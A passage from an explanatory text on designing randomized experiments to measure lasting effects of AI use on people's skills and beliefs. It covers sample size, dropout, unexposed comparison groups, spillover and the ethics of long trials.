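where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ corresponds to a 5 percent risk of a false positive, and $z_\beta = 0.84$ corresponds to an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which statisticians call 80 percent power. For an effect of 0.12, this gives

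$$n = \frac{2 \times 2.80^2}{0.12^2} \approx 1{,}090.$$

Halving the effect quadruples the number. The table adds two other questions that matter for hysteresis, with the same error rates.

| Aim | People per group |
|---|---|
| Detect an effect of 0.12 | 1,090 |
| Detect an effect of 0.06 | 4,360 |
| Show that an effect lies within ±0.06, if it is really zero | 4,760 |
| Detect a difference of 0.12 between the onset and removal effects | 2,180 |

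Answering the last question takes twice as many people per group as answering the first because it uses all four histories, and each adds its own random error. The whole study would need about 8,700 people. The required number grows quickly as an effect fades. The effect of political persuasion by AI had shrunk to 14 percent of its initial size after 5 to 10 months, and detecting what was left takes about 51 times as many people as detecting the original effect.

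Surveying people before the experiment starts can greatly reduce the number a study needs. If their first answers have a correlation of 0.7 with their last ones, adjusting for the first answers removes about half of the random variation, and the study needs about 560 people in each arm instead of 1,090. Assigning whole groups rather than individuals increases the number needed. If a school trial assigns classes of 25, and the results of two pupils in the same class have a correlation of 0.1, the number of pupils needed rises by a factor of $1 + 24 \times 0.1 = 3.4$, from 1,090 to about 3,700 in each arm, or 148 classes.

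Researchers also have to plan for dropout. In the *Talk2AI* study, 2,644 people registered for four weekly conversations with a chatbot, and only 814 completed all four.

### Who has never used it?

People with no exposure to AI are becoming hard to find. *Talk2AI* recruited Italian adults in spring 2025 and asked whether they had ever heard of language models like ChatGPT. Of the 770 people in the final sample, 69 said no. Differences in age, education and interest in technology would probably confound a comparison between such people and regular users. An experiment that randomly gave some of them access to a language model would be more useful.

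It is easier to find people who haven't used one particular system. A platform can assign new users at random when they sign up, or keep a new feature from a small group when it launches. Facebook began an experiment in 2013 that kept 0.5 percent of its users free of ads and was still running more than nine years later. People in such a group are unexposed only to the thing being tested. Someone who has never used a new chatbot may have used an older one for years, so the study would measure the new chatbot's effect on top of any effect the older one had.

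Where everyone has already used AI, researchers can still have one group try each problem before seeing the AI's answer and another group try it afterward. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a difference between such orders as a testable form of path dependence. Such a difference would show that the way people use AI has effects that outlast the session, but not what their abilities would be if they had never used it.

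The never-exposed group may also encounter the AI through other people, such as friends who repost what an algorithm has shown them or pupils who share a chatbot's answers. If this influences the comparison group in the same way, but more weakly, the measured effect will be too small. Assigning whole schools, workplaces or circles of friends to the same condition reduces this problem but requires a much larger sample. It is also the only way to detect a trap like the one in Lambiotte's model, in which a whole population gets stuck rather than individuals.

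Long experiments have other drawbacks. The company has to maintain an old version of its product and withhold a possibly better one from some users. Sigerson and colleagues add that companies often keep changing the new version during the experiment, so the result reflects a series of updates. Short experiments avoid these problems, but they include too many of the most active users and miss anyone who doesn't visit while they run.

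The longer researchers suspect an effect lasts, the harder it is to study ethically. If an AI system might permanently weaken a skill, giving it to unexposed people could do harm that ending the experiment wouldn't undo. Withdrawing the system can also do harm. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* notes that stopping all treatment during a washout is often unethical. A doctor who relies on software, for example, may miss a tumour without it. Researchers can reduce these risks by starting with short exposures and low-stakes skills, such as fractions or puzzles. They can also offer everyone retraining at the end, to a random half first and to the rest a few weeks later, which would test whether practice restores lost skills.
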